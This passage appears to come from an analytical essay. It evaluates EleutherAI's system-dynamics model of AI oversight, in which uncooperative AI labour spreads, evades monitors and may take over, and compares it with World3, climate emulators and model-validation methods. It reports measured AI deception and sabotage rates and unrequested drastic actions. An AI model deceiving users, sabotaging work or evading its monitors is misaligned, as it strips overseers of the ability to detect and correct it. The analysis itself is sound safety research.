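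The 35 per cent depends heavily on the ranges that EleutherAI chose. EleutherAI drew self-propagation evenly from 0.85 to 1.35, which gives uncooperative labour an advantage in about 70 per cent of draws, even though its central estimate is that there is no advantage. With the other parameters at their central values, the share stays under 10 per cent only if self-propagation is below about 0.7, which is outside the range. With those same values, self-propagation above 1.04 leads to takeover, and about 62 per cent of the range is above 1.04. A range centred on 1 would probably have produced a larger proportion of safe worlds.

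EleutherAI also classified each world by its share after 220 units of model time, by which point AI labour has grown by a factor of about 10⁹⁵, more than any real economy could grow. A world that crosses the line after an impossible amount of growth therefore counts as a failure, just like one that crosses it within a year. The 35 per cent describes where the equations settle, and a forecast for the next decade would need a different cut-off.

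The sampled worlds are more useful for studying warning signs. People can't see the true uncooperative share, but they can measure the observed rate of misbehaviour, which is the true share multiplied by the observed fraction. EleutherAI puts today's observed rate at about 2.5 per cent. If the rate is at or below that level when AI labour matches human labour, the chance that the world stays below the 10 per cent line rises from 35 to 60 per cent, and if the rate is higher, the chance falls to 29 per cent. The same test separates the worlds better when AI labour is five times human labour, with chances of 79 and 22 per cent.

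These percentages imply that only about a fifth of the sampled worlds pass the test at parity, and that about two-thirds of the worlds that end well fail it. A government that stopped all AI development after a failed test would therefore often do so in a world that would have turned out acceptably. A world that passes the test has a 40 per cent chance of ending above the line.

For every good path in the sample, there is also a bad path whose rate of observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely. That margin is wide compared with today's rate of 2.5 per cent, so more precise measurement might distinguish the paths in some of these pairs. About a third of the sampled paths differ from every good path by more than one percentage point at parity. A developer could therefore detect some failures of oversight from the rate of observed misbehaviour,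 but couldn't conclude from a low rate that oversight is working.

A sudden failure would be easier to notice than a gradual one. Uncooperative labour takes time to build up evasion, so a sharp rise in leakage temporarily increases observed misbehaviour. EleutherAI finds this temporary increase when it simulates the abrupt change described in *AI 2027*, but a steady rise to the same level of takeover can leave no obvious sign.

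### Omissions that make the forecast too high or too low

The basic model holds the rates of leakage and self-propagation constant, but uncooperative AI might find a new way to spread that works until developers block it. Such volatility raises the risk of an irreversible loss of control. When EleutherAI let both rates vary moderately over time, the proportion of safe worlds fell from 35 per cent to 29 per cent with mild fluctuations and to 25 per cent with occasional extreme ones. With larger variation, it fell to 27 and 20 per cent respectively.

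The model also gives all uncooperative labour the same self-propagation rate. Suppose half of it has a rate of 0.8 and half a rate of 1.2, for an average of 1. After one round, ignoring new leakage, the second half makes up 60 per cent of the pool and the average rate is 1.04, which is enough to cause takeover in the central case. Leakage would keep adding weaker propagators, so the real effect could be smaller, but ignoring this variation makes the central forecast too optimistic. EleutherAI suggests dividing each pool into several classes, which would add many new parameters that nobody has measured.

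Another assumption has the opposite effect. EleutherAI calibrates the model as if all of today's misbehaviour propagated itself, while acknowledging that most of it does not. For instance, when an AI model lies to a user about a failed task, the lie usually has no effect on how developers train its successor. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative share settles near 1.5 per cent instead of 25 per cent, which changes the forecast from a high-risk future to a fairly safe one.

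The model also has no policy response, so investment in monitoring and repair stays in the same proportion to AI development however much misbehaviour people see. Tripling the monitoring effort would bring the long-run share below 10 per cent. At a share of 10 per cent, this tripling would raise the observed fraction from 0.43 to 0.70 and the fixed fraction from 0.24 to 0.39. Faster repair is less effective, because developers can fix only what they have observed. The fix rate would have to rise about sixfold to bring the share below 10 per cent, and even an extremely high rate would leave the share at about 8 per cent.

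At the central resting point, observed misbehaviour would be 0.34 × 25, or about 8 per cent. This is more than three times today's rate, so people would have a reason to respond. If developers raised monitoring effort from today's level in proportion to observed misbehaviour, the same equations would settle at an uncooperative share of about 10 per cent. This balancing feedback would remove more than half of the forecast problem, provided that the response came soon enough and cooperative labour could still carry it out.

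The model measures time in doublings of AI labour, which also doesn't suit a response that takes a fixed number of months. EleutherAI estimates that the rate of a known kind of misbehaviour halves about every four months, and it divides the five-month doubling time of AI labour by this figure to get the fix rate of 1.27. If AI labour later doubled every three months while repair continued at its present speed, the fix rate would fall to about 0.76. With the other central values unchanged, the uncooperative pool would then take over. The forecast is independent of the speed of AI progress only if repair speeds up along with it.

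Finally, the model assumes that repair is never mistakenly applied to cooperative labour. Monitors with many false alarms would waste good work and discourage developers from using them. The model therefore understates the burden of control, and monitoring may need to more than triple, contrary to the model's estimate.

### How weak evidence enters the parameters

AI systems gathered most of the evidence for the parameters, and people made the final judgements. The evidence is thinnest where the forecast is most sensitive:

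| Quantity | Central value | Change that brings the share below 10% | Basis for the central value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labour | 0.062 | Halve it | Inferred from today's observed misbehaviour |
| Self-propagation | 1 | Reduce it to below 0.7 | An assumption of no advantage either way |
| Monitoring effort | Today's level | Triple it | Partly a judgement that evasion has a twofold advantage |
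| Fix rate | 1.27 | Raise it about sixfold | Repeated audits of Anthropic's models |

Figures from two companies support the observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5 per cent. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI's monitors found deception rates of about 4.8 per cent for its o3 model and 1.6 per cent for the later GPT-5.2. Google DeepMind found that its models sabotaged 2 to 3 per cent of simulated coding and research tasks, but only a fraction of a per cent when the scenarios were more natural. OpenAI's figures come from real use, mostly unrelated to building AI. DeepMind's tasks were more relevant but included deliberate temptations to misbehave.

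To estimate the true rate of misbehaviour from the observed rate, the modeller has to know what fraction people detect. EleutherAI uses 50 per cent, which makes the true rate 5 per cent. Its range of 30 to 90 per cent comes mostly from artificial tests of AI monitors. Today's observed rate is also consistent with people detecting only 7 per cent of misbehaviour and nearly 40 per cent of AI labour already being uncooperative. EleutherAI considers this implausible, but the observed rate alone can't rule it out.

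The leakage estimate relies on the true rate and on the assumption that leakage and repair are roughly in balance today. The calibrated range for the leakage rate is 0.062 to 0.083, depending on how fast misbehaviour is already declining. The central forecast of 25 per cent uses the bottom of this range. At the top, with everything else unchanged, the equations have no equilibrium short of takeover, and the forecast rises to 100 per cent.

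Self-propagation has no comparable measurement. EleutherAI supports the value of 1 by arguing that cooperative AI could copy any successful strategy that uncooperative AI discovers. Independent evaluators agree that current frontier models can't yet replicate on their own outside a test, but a trait could also spread without replication if a model influences its successor's training data.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a short guide to the model, defends small models against the objection that deceptive AI would break any regular pattern. It argues that deception corrupts measurements first, and that the underlying rates of leakage and propagation are harder to disturb. This may be true, but modellers have to estimate the leakage rate from the corrupted measurements. If deception halved the observed fraction without anyone noticing, modellers would underestimate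 leakage.

### One successful postdiction and its rivals

The system dynamics model makes a postdiction, which is a prediction about data that already exist. It implies that a newer audit will find more misbehaviour in the same AI model than an older audit did, because monitoring has improved while the AI model's means of evasion have not. EleutherAI found this pattern in Anthropic's published model assessments, where the misbehaviour scores of unchanged models tended to rise from one assessment to the next. The assessments use Petri, a tool in which one AI model puts another through simulated scenarios and a third scores the results.

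Changes in the test could also have raised the scores. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could provoke the behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". That version added 70 scenarios, bringing the total to 181. The developers also made existing scenarios more realistic. Most kinds of misbehaviour stayed at similar rates, but unprompted initiative (taking drastic actions that nobody requested) fell. Some AI models had overlooked the temptations once these were less obvious. A new version of the test can therefore raise or lower a score without any change in how well auditors detect misbehaviour.

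EleutherAI's comparison spans Petri 2.0 to 3.0, and the judging models changed with each assessment. Anthropic describes major architectural changes in version 3.0, along with work on realism. Auditors would have to run the old and new methods on the same AI model in the same scenarios to tell whether detection improved or the test changed. They would also have to check whether the new method produces more false alarms.

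Even a clean result would support only a small part of the model. Any model in which auditors improve predicts that they will find more in old systems, whether it has no self-propagation or has uncooperative AI taking over. The postdiction therefore can't help a forecaster choose between long-run shares of 1.5 and 25 per cent. It's also a weak backtest because EleutherAI estimated the fix rate from the same assessments, although it compared AI models for that estimate and audits for the postdiction.

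Two further predictions would distinguish the theories better. If policy doesn't change, EleutherAI expects observed misbehaviour to accelerate as AI labour replaces human labour, because self-propagation becomes a larger source of new misbehaviour. It also expects researchers to find misbehaviour passing from one AI model to another. Acceleration alone could mean that alignment is getting harder, but acceleration and measured transmission together would be evidence for the model's central feedback.

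Researchers could also estimate how much misbehaviour today's audits miss. If developers kept old AI models and the conditions in which people used them, later auditors could retest the models with better tools. Once improved audits found little additional misbehaviour, the total found would approximate the old model's true rate. The estimate would arrive late, perhaps after several new generations of models, but it would replace the assumed 50 per cent detection rate with a measured one.

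### Other models with other feedbacks

The AI Safety Camp's 2026 model of pausing AI includes the political response that the EleutherAI model lacks. In the model, present harms and feared future harms create public grievance, which then leads to regulation. Activists speed up this last step, and vested interests slow it down.

The team also built a smaller model of a growing capacity and a limiter that tries to catch up with it. A pair of equations with the behaviour they describe is

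dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = c(C − L)

where C is the capacity, L is the limiter, and a and c are constants. The gap C − L grows at the rate a − c. If c is smaller than a, capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal it grows in a straight line, and if c is larger it levels off. The team concluded that only the ratio of the two rates determines which of these happens, and that the other variables affect the scale and timing.

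That conclusion fails if the limiter responds to an old value of the gap. With a = 1 and c = 2 per year, capacity levels off when the response is immediate. If the delay is longer than about seven months, the gap swings more and more widely and never closes. The team's larger model does include losses and delays at each step from harm to regulation.

The larger model is less suitable for estimating tail risk. It replaces separate incidents with a steady incident rate, although the team recognises that major incidents at unpredictable times often drive public anger. The team also revised the model's logic when it produced outcomes that seemed implausible, which could remove the unprecedented outcomes that a tail forecast should include. They had not yet tested how sensitive the results were to the parameters. Their stated aim was to make causal assumptions explicit, and they used the simulations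 mainly to check consistency, which is more defensible than using them to forecast.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026, *npj Complexity*) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models of populations and ecosystems, in which populations can grow, collapse or cross a threshold. An indicator is less demanding than a full forecast because it can signal that a system is approaching a threshold without predicting the date or the eventual outcome. Using one still requires evidence that AI systems behave enough like the populations in those models.

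Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, work out one such threshold. They consider a population of N misaligned agents that can add to its own numbers. In each period the agents make a joint attempt to do so, which succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κN agents on average, and a fraction μ of existing agents is lost whether or not the attempt succeeds. The expected population grows if

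p(N) > μ/κ

If agents act alone, their chance of success doesn't depend on N, so a population of any size grows or shrinks at the same proportional rate. If they collaborate, a larger group may succeed more often. Suppose μ is 0.1 and κ is 0.5, so that a population grows only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. A group of 10 agents with a 5 per cent chance would shrink by 7.5 per cent per period, while a group of 1,000 with a 30 per cent chance would grow by 5 per cent. Testing only the small group would wrongly suggest that the large one would shrink too.

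Crawley and Tanaka don't intend the model to make precise predictions. It assumes unlimited resources and a constant rate of loss. If larger populations were easier to detect, the loss rate would rise with N, and this balancing feedback could raise the threshold or stop growth. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measuring how collective ability changes, and re-estimating the threshold for each new generation of AI.

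The EleutherAI model can't produce a threshold of this kind, because its equations depend only on shares. In the model, an uncooperative share of 1 per cent has the same effect in a labour force of a thousand agents as in one of a million. If uncooperative agents become more effective by collaborating in larger numbers, their rate of self-propagation will rise as the AI labour force grows, even if their share stays the same. Assuming a constant rate would then make the long-run forecast too optimistic, and measuring only the share would not reveal the error.

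## How small models of overshoot have fared for resources and climate

EleutherAI's model of oversight is too new for anyone to have checked its long-run forecast. Small models of overshoot have a longer record in two other fields. Researchers have used a system dynamics model of the world's resources to make forecasts since 1972, and climate scientists have repeatedly compared simple climate models with larger ones.

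### World3 and its delays

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. Their model, World3, extended an earlier one by Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics. It simulates population, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and persistent pollution from 1900 to 2100.

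In World3, industry reinvests part of its output, so capital grows exponentially while resources are easy to extract. The stock of resources can only fall, and as it does, industry has to use more of its capital for extraction and has less output left to reinvest. Once investment no longer replaces the capital that wears out, capital shrinks. Farming and health care depend on industry, so population eventually falls too. In the "standard run", which assumes no major change in policy, industry stops growing and begins to shrink in the first half of the twenty-first century.

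Several delays make the overshoot worse. Pollution takes years to do its damage, and population keeps growing after birth rates fall because many young people have yet to have children. In the earlier example of AI agents, a delay made the number of agents swing above and below its limit. In World3 the overshoot also lowers the limit, because overused land loses fertility and spent resources don't return, so the simulated world collapses instead of recovering.

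The modellers assumed about 250 years' supply of resources at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows at a continuous rate g, a supply of S years lasts

ln(1 + gS)/g

years. At 4 per cent growth, 250 years' supply lasts 60 years, and twice as much lasts only 76. When the modellers doubled the resources in World3 itself, industry grew for longer and the model collapsed from pollution instead.

### The dispute over technical progress

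William Nordhaus (1973), in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, objected that Forrester's earlier model, which has much in common with World3, took none of its relationships from data. He added that it left out technical progress and the replacement of scarce materials by others. Changing such assumptions greatly changed the forecast. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misread the link between living standards and births. The model's curve holds food, crowding and pollution fixed, but all three vary in Nordhaus's data. This reply answers his point about births, but not the lack of data for the other relationships.

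A group at the University of Sussex examined World3 in *Models of Doom* (Cole, Freeman and colleagues, 1973). *The Limits to Growth* had mostly modeled better technology as a one-time improvement, such as a fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output. The Sussex group found that adding continued yearly progress postponed the collapse indefinitely.

The formula for the resource supply shows why continuing gains in efficiency matter. Suppose a supply would last 250 years at the starting rate of use, but demand for goods grows by 4 per cent a year. Without gains in efficiency, the supply lasts 60 years. If the resources needed for each unit of goods fall by 2 per cent a year, resource use grows by about 2 per cent a year and the supply lasts 90 years. If they fall by 5 per cent a year, resource use shrinks by about 1 per cent a year. All future use then adds up to only 100 years' worth at the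 starting rate, so the supply never runs out.

The modellers replied that the Sussex group had assumed its conclusion by letting technology improve in every sector for ever, without cost or delay. In their 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, they made technology respond to shortages, but only after a delay and at a cost in capital. Some runs with this change still ended in collapse.

Each side had a reasonable objection to the other. The 1972 version of World3 had no way for scarcity to prompt inventions that would relieve it, and the Sussex version assumed that technical progress cost nothing. The forecast depended on how soon invention would respond to scarcity, how fast it would proceed and how much it would cost, and data from the early 1970s couldn't settle these questions.

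### What fifty years of data have tested

In 2008 Graham Turner compared World3's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted well, while scenarios with comprehensive technology or deliberate stabilisation fitted worse. He reached a similar conclusion in later updates. Gaya Herrington (2021) compared more recent data with four scenarios and found that the runs with doubled resources and with comprehensive technology fitted best. Growth stops at about the same time in both, but collapse follows in the first and a moderate decline in the second. The data couldn't show which of the two the world was following.

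Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023) recalibrated World3's parameters to recent data. Most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later, but the model still projected overshoot and collapse. They kept World3's equations, so recalibrating would not have fixed a structural error in the model.

A match before the turning point is weak evidence because the mechanism that causes the turn has hardly acted yet. In the original World3, extraction takes 5 per cent of industrial capital as long as at least 60 per cent of the resources remain. The share then climbs steeply. The last column below gives a rough timing, on the assumption that 250 years' supply remains at the start and that use grows by 4 per cent a year:

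| Resources remaining | Share of capital needed for extraction | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0 |
| 60% | 5% | 40 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |
| 40% | 20% | 49 |
| 30% | 50% | 52 |

In the model, the share of capital that extraction takes stays flat for 40 years and then rises tenfold in 12. An alternative model in which the share was always 5 per cent would fit the first 40 years equally well but would not forecast a collapse from rising extraction costs. Data on how much capital extraction takes as deposits run down would distinguish the two models better than another decade of population and output figures.

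Turner and Herrington also used proxies such as carbon dioxide in their comparisons, because nobody can measure the world's total stock of usable resources and World3's "persistent pollution" combines many substances. The match is good evidence that World3 described the growth phase reasonably well, which many of its critics did not expect, but it provides little evidence about the collapse.

### How simple climate models work and who checks them

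Climate scientists can compare their small models with larger ones, called Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and carbon cycle in detail. These take too much computing to run for thousands of emissions scenarios, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used simpler models trained on Earth system models to project global temperature for its Sixth Assessment, as Wells et al. (2023) note in *Understanding pattern scaling errors across a range of emissions pathways*.

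A common simple model has two layers. Let T be the warming of the surface, D the warming of the deep ocean and F the extra heating from greenhouse gases:

C dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − D)

C₀ dD/dt = γ(T − D)

C and C₀ are the heat capacities of the two layers. λ measures how much more heat the planet loses to space for each degree of surface warming, and γ measures how fast heat passes into the deep ocean. Eftekhari, Folini and colleagues (2025), in *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics*, use values averaged over larger models, with λ at 1.13, γ at 0.73 and F at 3.45 for a doubling of carbon dioxide. While the deep ocean is still cold, the surface settles at about 3.45/(1.13 + 0.73), or 1.9 degrees Celsius. Over centuries the deep ocean warms too, and the surface approaches 3.45/1.13, or 3.1 degrees.

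In this model, the deep ocean delays surface cooling after a peak. If F returned to zero when the deep ocean had warmed by 1 degree, the surface would stay about 0.4 degrees warmer than at the start. But with λ and γ constant, both layers always cool back to their starting temperatures eventually, so the model can represent a temporary overshoot in temperature but not an irreversible change.

Climate scientists test such models by running many of them on the same scenarios. *Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project phase 3* (Romero-Prieto, Sandstad and colleagues, 2026) describes the history of the main project. In the first phase, each team submitted a single best-estimate run, and the models as a group reproduced past warming and the behaviour of larger models well enough to be used. The second phase compared each model's range of forecasts with observations and with larger models,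 and no model did well on every measure.

These phases had two weaknesses that would also affect a comparison of AI models. Each team calibrated its own model in its own way, so the organisers couldn't easily tell whether forecasts differed because of the equations or the calibration. They also checked few measures beyond global temperature and heating, so errors could cancel unnoticed. *Errors in simple climate model emulations of past and future global temperature* describes such cancellation in a two-layer model, whose error could exceed 0.5 degrees in a given year. In some periods, its errors for greenhouse gases and for aerosols (fine particles, many of which cool the planet) had opposite signs, which made the model look more accurate than it was.

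The third phase, whose protocol appeared in August 2026, offers all teams the same calibration benchmarks and sets 97 experiments. Several reverse the growth that earlier tests concentrated on. In one, emissions stay at 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century, stop for a century, and are then replaced by removals of 10 billion tonnes a year for another century. By the end, people have removed as much carbon as they emitted, so any remaining difference from the starting climate shows how much the path of emissions matters. Larger models run closely related experiments, so modellers can check whether a simple model gets that difference right.

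### When emissions or temperatures fall

Eftekhari and colleagues show that a small model's error can depend on the period used to calibrate it. Their emulator divides the world's carbon among three or four boxes, such as the atmosphere, the land and the upper and deep ocean. Each year a fixed fraction of the carbon in one box flows to the next. They set these fractions to match how carbon is absorbed in larger models after a sudden release of 100 billion tonnes.

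They then tested the emulator on a scenario in which emissions stop after totalling 1,000 billion tonnes. When calibrated to pre-industrial conditions, it left too little carbon dioxide in the air, and when calibrated to the present day, it left too much at the moment emissions stopped. In larger models, land and oceans absorb carbon less efficiently as emissions accumulate and the planet warms. The emulator's fractions are fixed, so the first calibration keeps the strong absorption of 1750 throughout, and the second applies today's weaker absorption from the beginning.

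Fixed fractions also make the effects of emission and removal equal and opposite. If 40 per cent of an emission is still in the air after a century, then 40 per cent of the reduction from an equal removal also remains after a century. A larger model does not show this symmetry. The discrepancy is small for 100 billion tonnes and grows with the amount, so the emulator is least reliable for the large removals that would follow a severe overshoot.

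Adding the right feedback helped more than adding detail. In a scenario with no climate policy, adding a fourth box for land to the three-box version barely changed the forecast of carbon dioxide in 2100. Eftekhari and colleagues then let deforestation reduce how much carbon land can hold. Starting from the same level in 2015, this version had 1 per cent more carbon in the air than the three-box version by 2020 and 6 per cent more by 2100, which added 0.2 degrees of warming. A check against data from the first five years would probably not have revealed that the three-box version lacked this feedback.

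The version with deforestation closely matched the larger models' average warming in two intermediate emissions scenarios. In the lowest-emissions scenario, however, the calibration that best matched warming in 2100 had unusually fast absorption, while in the highest-emissions scenario it had unusually slow absorption. A modeller who chose a middle absorption rate would have underestimated warming in the most dangerous scenario.

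Emulators that learn statistical patterns have a related weakness. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) trains an emulator on a low and a high emissions scenario and tests it on two in between. The paper describes the emulator as an interpolation algorithm that is not expected to work outside its training range. Even a scenario no more extreme than the training scenarios can be new to an emulator, if emissions fall in a way that the training data never included.

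In *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (Womack, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026), the emulator's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of training scenarios. Emissions of different substances tend to rise and fall together in standard scenarios, so an emulator trained on six such scenarios learned the substances' combined effect and overestimated the cooling from sulphur. Its predictions were inaccurate for a test scenario in which people inject sulphur to limit warming while greenhouse gas emissions stay high.

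Womack and colleagues instead used a simple climate model to design the training scenario. They trained an emulator, measured its error on a range of test scenarios, calculated how each year's emissions in the training data had affected that error, adjusted the emissions and repeated the process. One scenario designed this way produced a better emulator than the six standard ones, including on most scenarios that were not used in the design.

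Womack and colleagues also ran two of the designed scenarios through a more complex climate model. One had only a short period in which people removed more carbon than they emitted, and the emulator trained on it predicted overshoot poorly. The other had long periods of falling and negative emissions. Training on this second scenario reduced the error on a set of alternative policy scenarios by 27 per cent compared with training on the six standard scenarios, and training on both designed scenarios reduced it by 33 per cent. Extreme training data alone were not enough. When they designed a scenario only for idealised experiments, such as a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the emulator became much worse at almost everything else.

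There is also evidence that simple emulators can work under overshoot. Bouabid, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence that end-of-century emulation errors under overshoot remain largely within internal variability*, tested one that predicts local climate from global temperature alone. It therefore predicts the same climate for a region at 2 degrees of warming whether the world is heating up or cooling down. Its errors were still smaller than natural variability in 99 per cent of land regions at the end of an aggressive overshoot scenario. The exceptions were mostly regions where aerosol emissions had fallen quickly, and adding a measure of aerosols to the emulator reduced the errors there.

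This result is encouraging for ordinary planning, but it comes from a single Earth system model and covers only temperature and rainfall to the end of the century. An error smaller than natural variability can also matter for extremes. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, an error of half a standard deviation made a rare failure look one-ninth as likely as it was.

### Changes that the climate models leave out

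These tests often leave out the most serious irreversible changes. Eftekhari and colleagues omit carbon stored in permafrost, which thawing could quickly return to the air. The two-layer model above has no ice sheets, so a forecast of when temperature will return to 1.5 degrees doesn't show whether an ice sheet will survive the time spent above that level.

A model with constant feedbacks misses such thresholds, as in the earlier example of a planet that freezes over. *Traditional and novel approaches to palaeoclimate modelling* (Crucifix, 2012) gives an example from the end of an ice age about 400,000 years ago, when the ice retreated even though sunlight varied only weakly. A stable linear model can't respond strongly to such a small change, while models with changing feedbacks can have two or three stable states and jump between them. The geological record can therefore reveal behaviour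 that modern temperature records don't yet contain.

Larger models have omissions and biases of their own, so a small model that matches one perfectly may still not match the Earth. Smith, Ramme and colleagues (2026) note in *Overshoot and (ir)reversibility to 2300 in two CO2-emissions driven Earth System models* that modellers usually feed Earth system models a fixed path of carbon dioxide instead of emissions. The carbon cycle then can't alter the path, so the results may understate how much carbon-cycle feedbacks contribute to differences between forecasts. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* that an emulator built to replace a physical model will reproduce its biases.

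### What carries over to AI

Comparing small models of AI development with past data has the same weakness as the World3 comparisons, because almost all the data on AI come from a period when people still did most of the research and could correct most systems. As with extraction costs in World3, forecasters would learn more from data on the disputed mechanism, such as whether repairs to AI systems slow down as those systems do more of the work.

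The reversal in the carbon emulator suggests a similar problem for models of AI oversight. A modeller who measures the strength of oversight while AI systems are fairly simple may assume that it stays strong, while one who measures it during a difficult transition may assume that it was always weak and will never recover. Eftekhari and colleagues could tell which way each calibration erred by comparing it with larger models, but a modeller of AI development would have no such models and would not know even the direction of the error.

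Developers could use the same method to design training scenarios for surrogates of AI systems that can be run. A surrogate can't separate the effects of an agent's abilities, permissions and supervision if it is trained only on tests in which all three increase together. Developers could vary them independently, and include tests in which they withdraw permissions or restore supervision after a failure. Those tests would correspond to climate scenarios with falling emissions.

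Modellers of AI development could also compare their models using shared scenarios and a common calibration. EleutherAI's model and the AI Safety Camp's model measure different things, so the teams would first have to agree on common outputs, but the runs would take very little computing. The comparison would show how much of the disagreement comes from the equations, but not which equations are right.

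The successes of simple climate models carry over to AI much less well. Carbon that leaves the air has to go somewhere, which rules out many sets of equations before anyone looks at the data. Climate modellers can also check their forecasts against more than a century of temperature measurements, the geological record and dozens of larger models. Small models of AI development resemble World3 more closely, because they depend on how people and institutions will respond to conditions they have not yet faced. Physical limits on electricity and chip production may help forecasters bound the growth of computing power, but these limits don't determine whether developers will notice a loss of oversight in time or how they will respond.

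## Testing a surrogate against the feedbacks it leaves out

Even fifty years of data could barely test World3's forecast of collapse. Modellers of AI development can't wait that long, so they need to test for missing feedbacks directly. Some of these tests require only the model's equations and some knowledge of the target, but the most demanding require new observations.

### Checking the structure and pushing it to extremes

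The most familiar test compares a model with history. *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics* (Featherston and Doolan) reports that system dynamics researchers generally consider this one of the weakest ways to build confidence in a model, although some consultants treat it as the most important. *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983) argued that no single test can establish validity and that modellers have to test along many dimensions. In 1980, Jay Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests, which *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* later used as a starting point for testing models of critical infrastructure.

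*Model validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) sets out an order for tests of this kind. Before running the model, the modeller checks each equation against what people know about the target. The causal link should exist, the parameter should be realistic, the units should agree without an invented scaling factor, and the equation should still make sense at extreme values.

The earlier equations for a growing capacity C and its limiter L, dC/dt = a(C − L) and dL/dt = c(C − L), fail the last check. If a is 1, c is 2, capacity starts at 1 and the limiter starts at 3, capacity settles at −1, which is impossible. The equations may still describe a limiter that lags behind capacity, but they are unsuitable for one that starts far ahead.

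The next step is to run the whole model under extreme conditions. *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* shows why this reveals more than checking its fit to historical data. Barlas simulated an epidemic in a growing population, treated the simulation as the real world, and built flawed models of it. People who recovered became immune but later lost their immunity, so cases rose and fell about every 32 months. Births made the waves grow over time.

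One of the flawed models replaced every feedback through births and deaths with a constant inflow of about 23 people a month. It matched the observed cases very well. When Barlas reran the simulated world with different random noise, the new run matched the original hardly any better than the flawed model did.

Barlas then made recovery practically impossible, and this extreme condition exposed the feedback missing from the flawed model. Cases shot up in both the simulated world and the flawed model. They then steadily declined in the simulated world, because visibly sick people had no children and the population shrank, but kept drifting upwards in the flawed model, because its inflow of people didn't depend on how many were sick.

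The same model passed another of Barlas's tests, which checks whether a model is sensitive to the same parameters as the target. A model with a different flaw failed that test. It assumed permanent immunity, and Barlas had tuned its birth rate to reproduce the waves. Halving fertility in this model lengthened the time between waves from 35 to 60 months, but in the simulated world it only slowed the upward trend.

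Barlas knew how his simulated world would behave without recovery, but a modeller of AI development has to rely on what experts expect under extreme conditions. Experts would agree that a model with no human or AI researchers should show no research progress, but they may disagree about what happens when AI systems do all the research. A model can therefore pass every extreme-condition test on which experts agree and still be wrong about fully automated research, the case that matters most. Barlas's *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996) also reported that system dynamics had put little explicit effort into validation.

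### Switching feedbacks on and off

A modeller who suspects that a feedback is missing can add it, recalibrate the model to the same past data and run it again. They can also remove the existing feedbacks one at a time. In each test, they should record how far the average forecast moves and whether the conclusion changes, for example from "oversight keeps up" to "oversight fails".

Whether an omitted feedback changes a surrogate's conclusion depends on how close the forecast already is to the threshold. Suppose each new jailbreak helps attackers find another 0.5 on average, so that one original jailbreak eventually leads to 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2, in total. If a developer's staff can deal with 4, removing the feedback halves the forecast to 1 but doesn't change the conclusion that they can cope. If they could deal with only 2.5, adding a feedback of 0.15 to the original 0.5 would raise the total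 to about 2.9, which is more than they could handle.

A tail risk may be judged by whether its probability exceeds a stated limit. In the earlier climate example, leaving out a feedback of 0.1 cut the estimated chance of more than 8 degrees of warming from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. If the limit were 5 per cent, that omission would make an unacceptable risk appear acceptable.

This test can justify keeping a feedback that looks unimportant in today's data. Mass and Senge argue in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables* that modellers should choose variables by their effect on the whole model's behaviour, because statistical tests on a single equation mainly show whether the data are useful for estimating a given variable.

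Testing feedbacks one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the jailbreak model omits two feedbacks of 0.15 each, one from users sharing jailbreaks with one another and one from overworked staff taking longer to fix them. Suppose also that the staff can handle a total of at most 4. Adding either feedback alone raises the total from 2 to 2.9, but adding both raises it to 5. Ten candidate feedbacks have 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, few enough for a surrogate to run them all, though the modeller can only include feedbacks that someone has thought of.

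### Searching for assumptions that break the conclusion

Parameters can also combine in ways that a modeller doesn't expect. In *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, Miller (1998) proposed using a search algorithm to try to "break" a model's implications. The modeller expresses the conclusion as a number and gives each parameter a plausible range, and the algorithm searches for the combination that changes the number most. A genetic algorithm, for instance, keeps the combinations that come closest to breaking the conclusion, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats. Miller tested the method on World3 and found small but powerful nonlinear effects that may point to weaknesses in the model.

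Now suppose that each jailbreak reaches 5 attackers, 40 per cent of them try to adapt it, and 30 per cent of those succeed. Each jailbreak then leads directly to 5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.6, new ones, and the eventual total is 2.5. Each of the three numbers could be up to 20 per cent higher or lower. Raising any one by 20 per cent increases the total to only 3.6, but raising all three by that much gives 1.04 new jailbreaks for each old one, so the total grows without limit.

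If the modeller drew the three numbers evenly and independently from their ranges, only about 1 draw in 5,000 would produce unlimited growth, so a set of 1,000 random draws would miss it about 80 per cent of the time. A directed search finds it easily because raising any of the numbers raises the total. The search shows that unlimited growth is compatible with the stated ranges, but does not show how likely it is. The probability could be much higher than 1 in 5,000 if the three numbers tend to rise together, as they might when attackers become more skilled.

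If a search finds no bad outcomes, that is reassuring only about the equations it searched. In the earlier model of AI agents, an algorithm that varied only the growth rate would never find the overshoot that a delay causes. When the surrogate stands in for an AI system, a developer can at least run the system on the worst cases the search finds to check whether they are real.

### Testing the surrogate in an invented world

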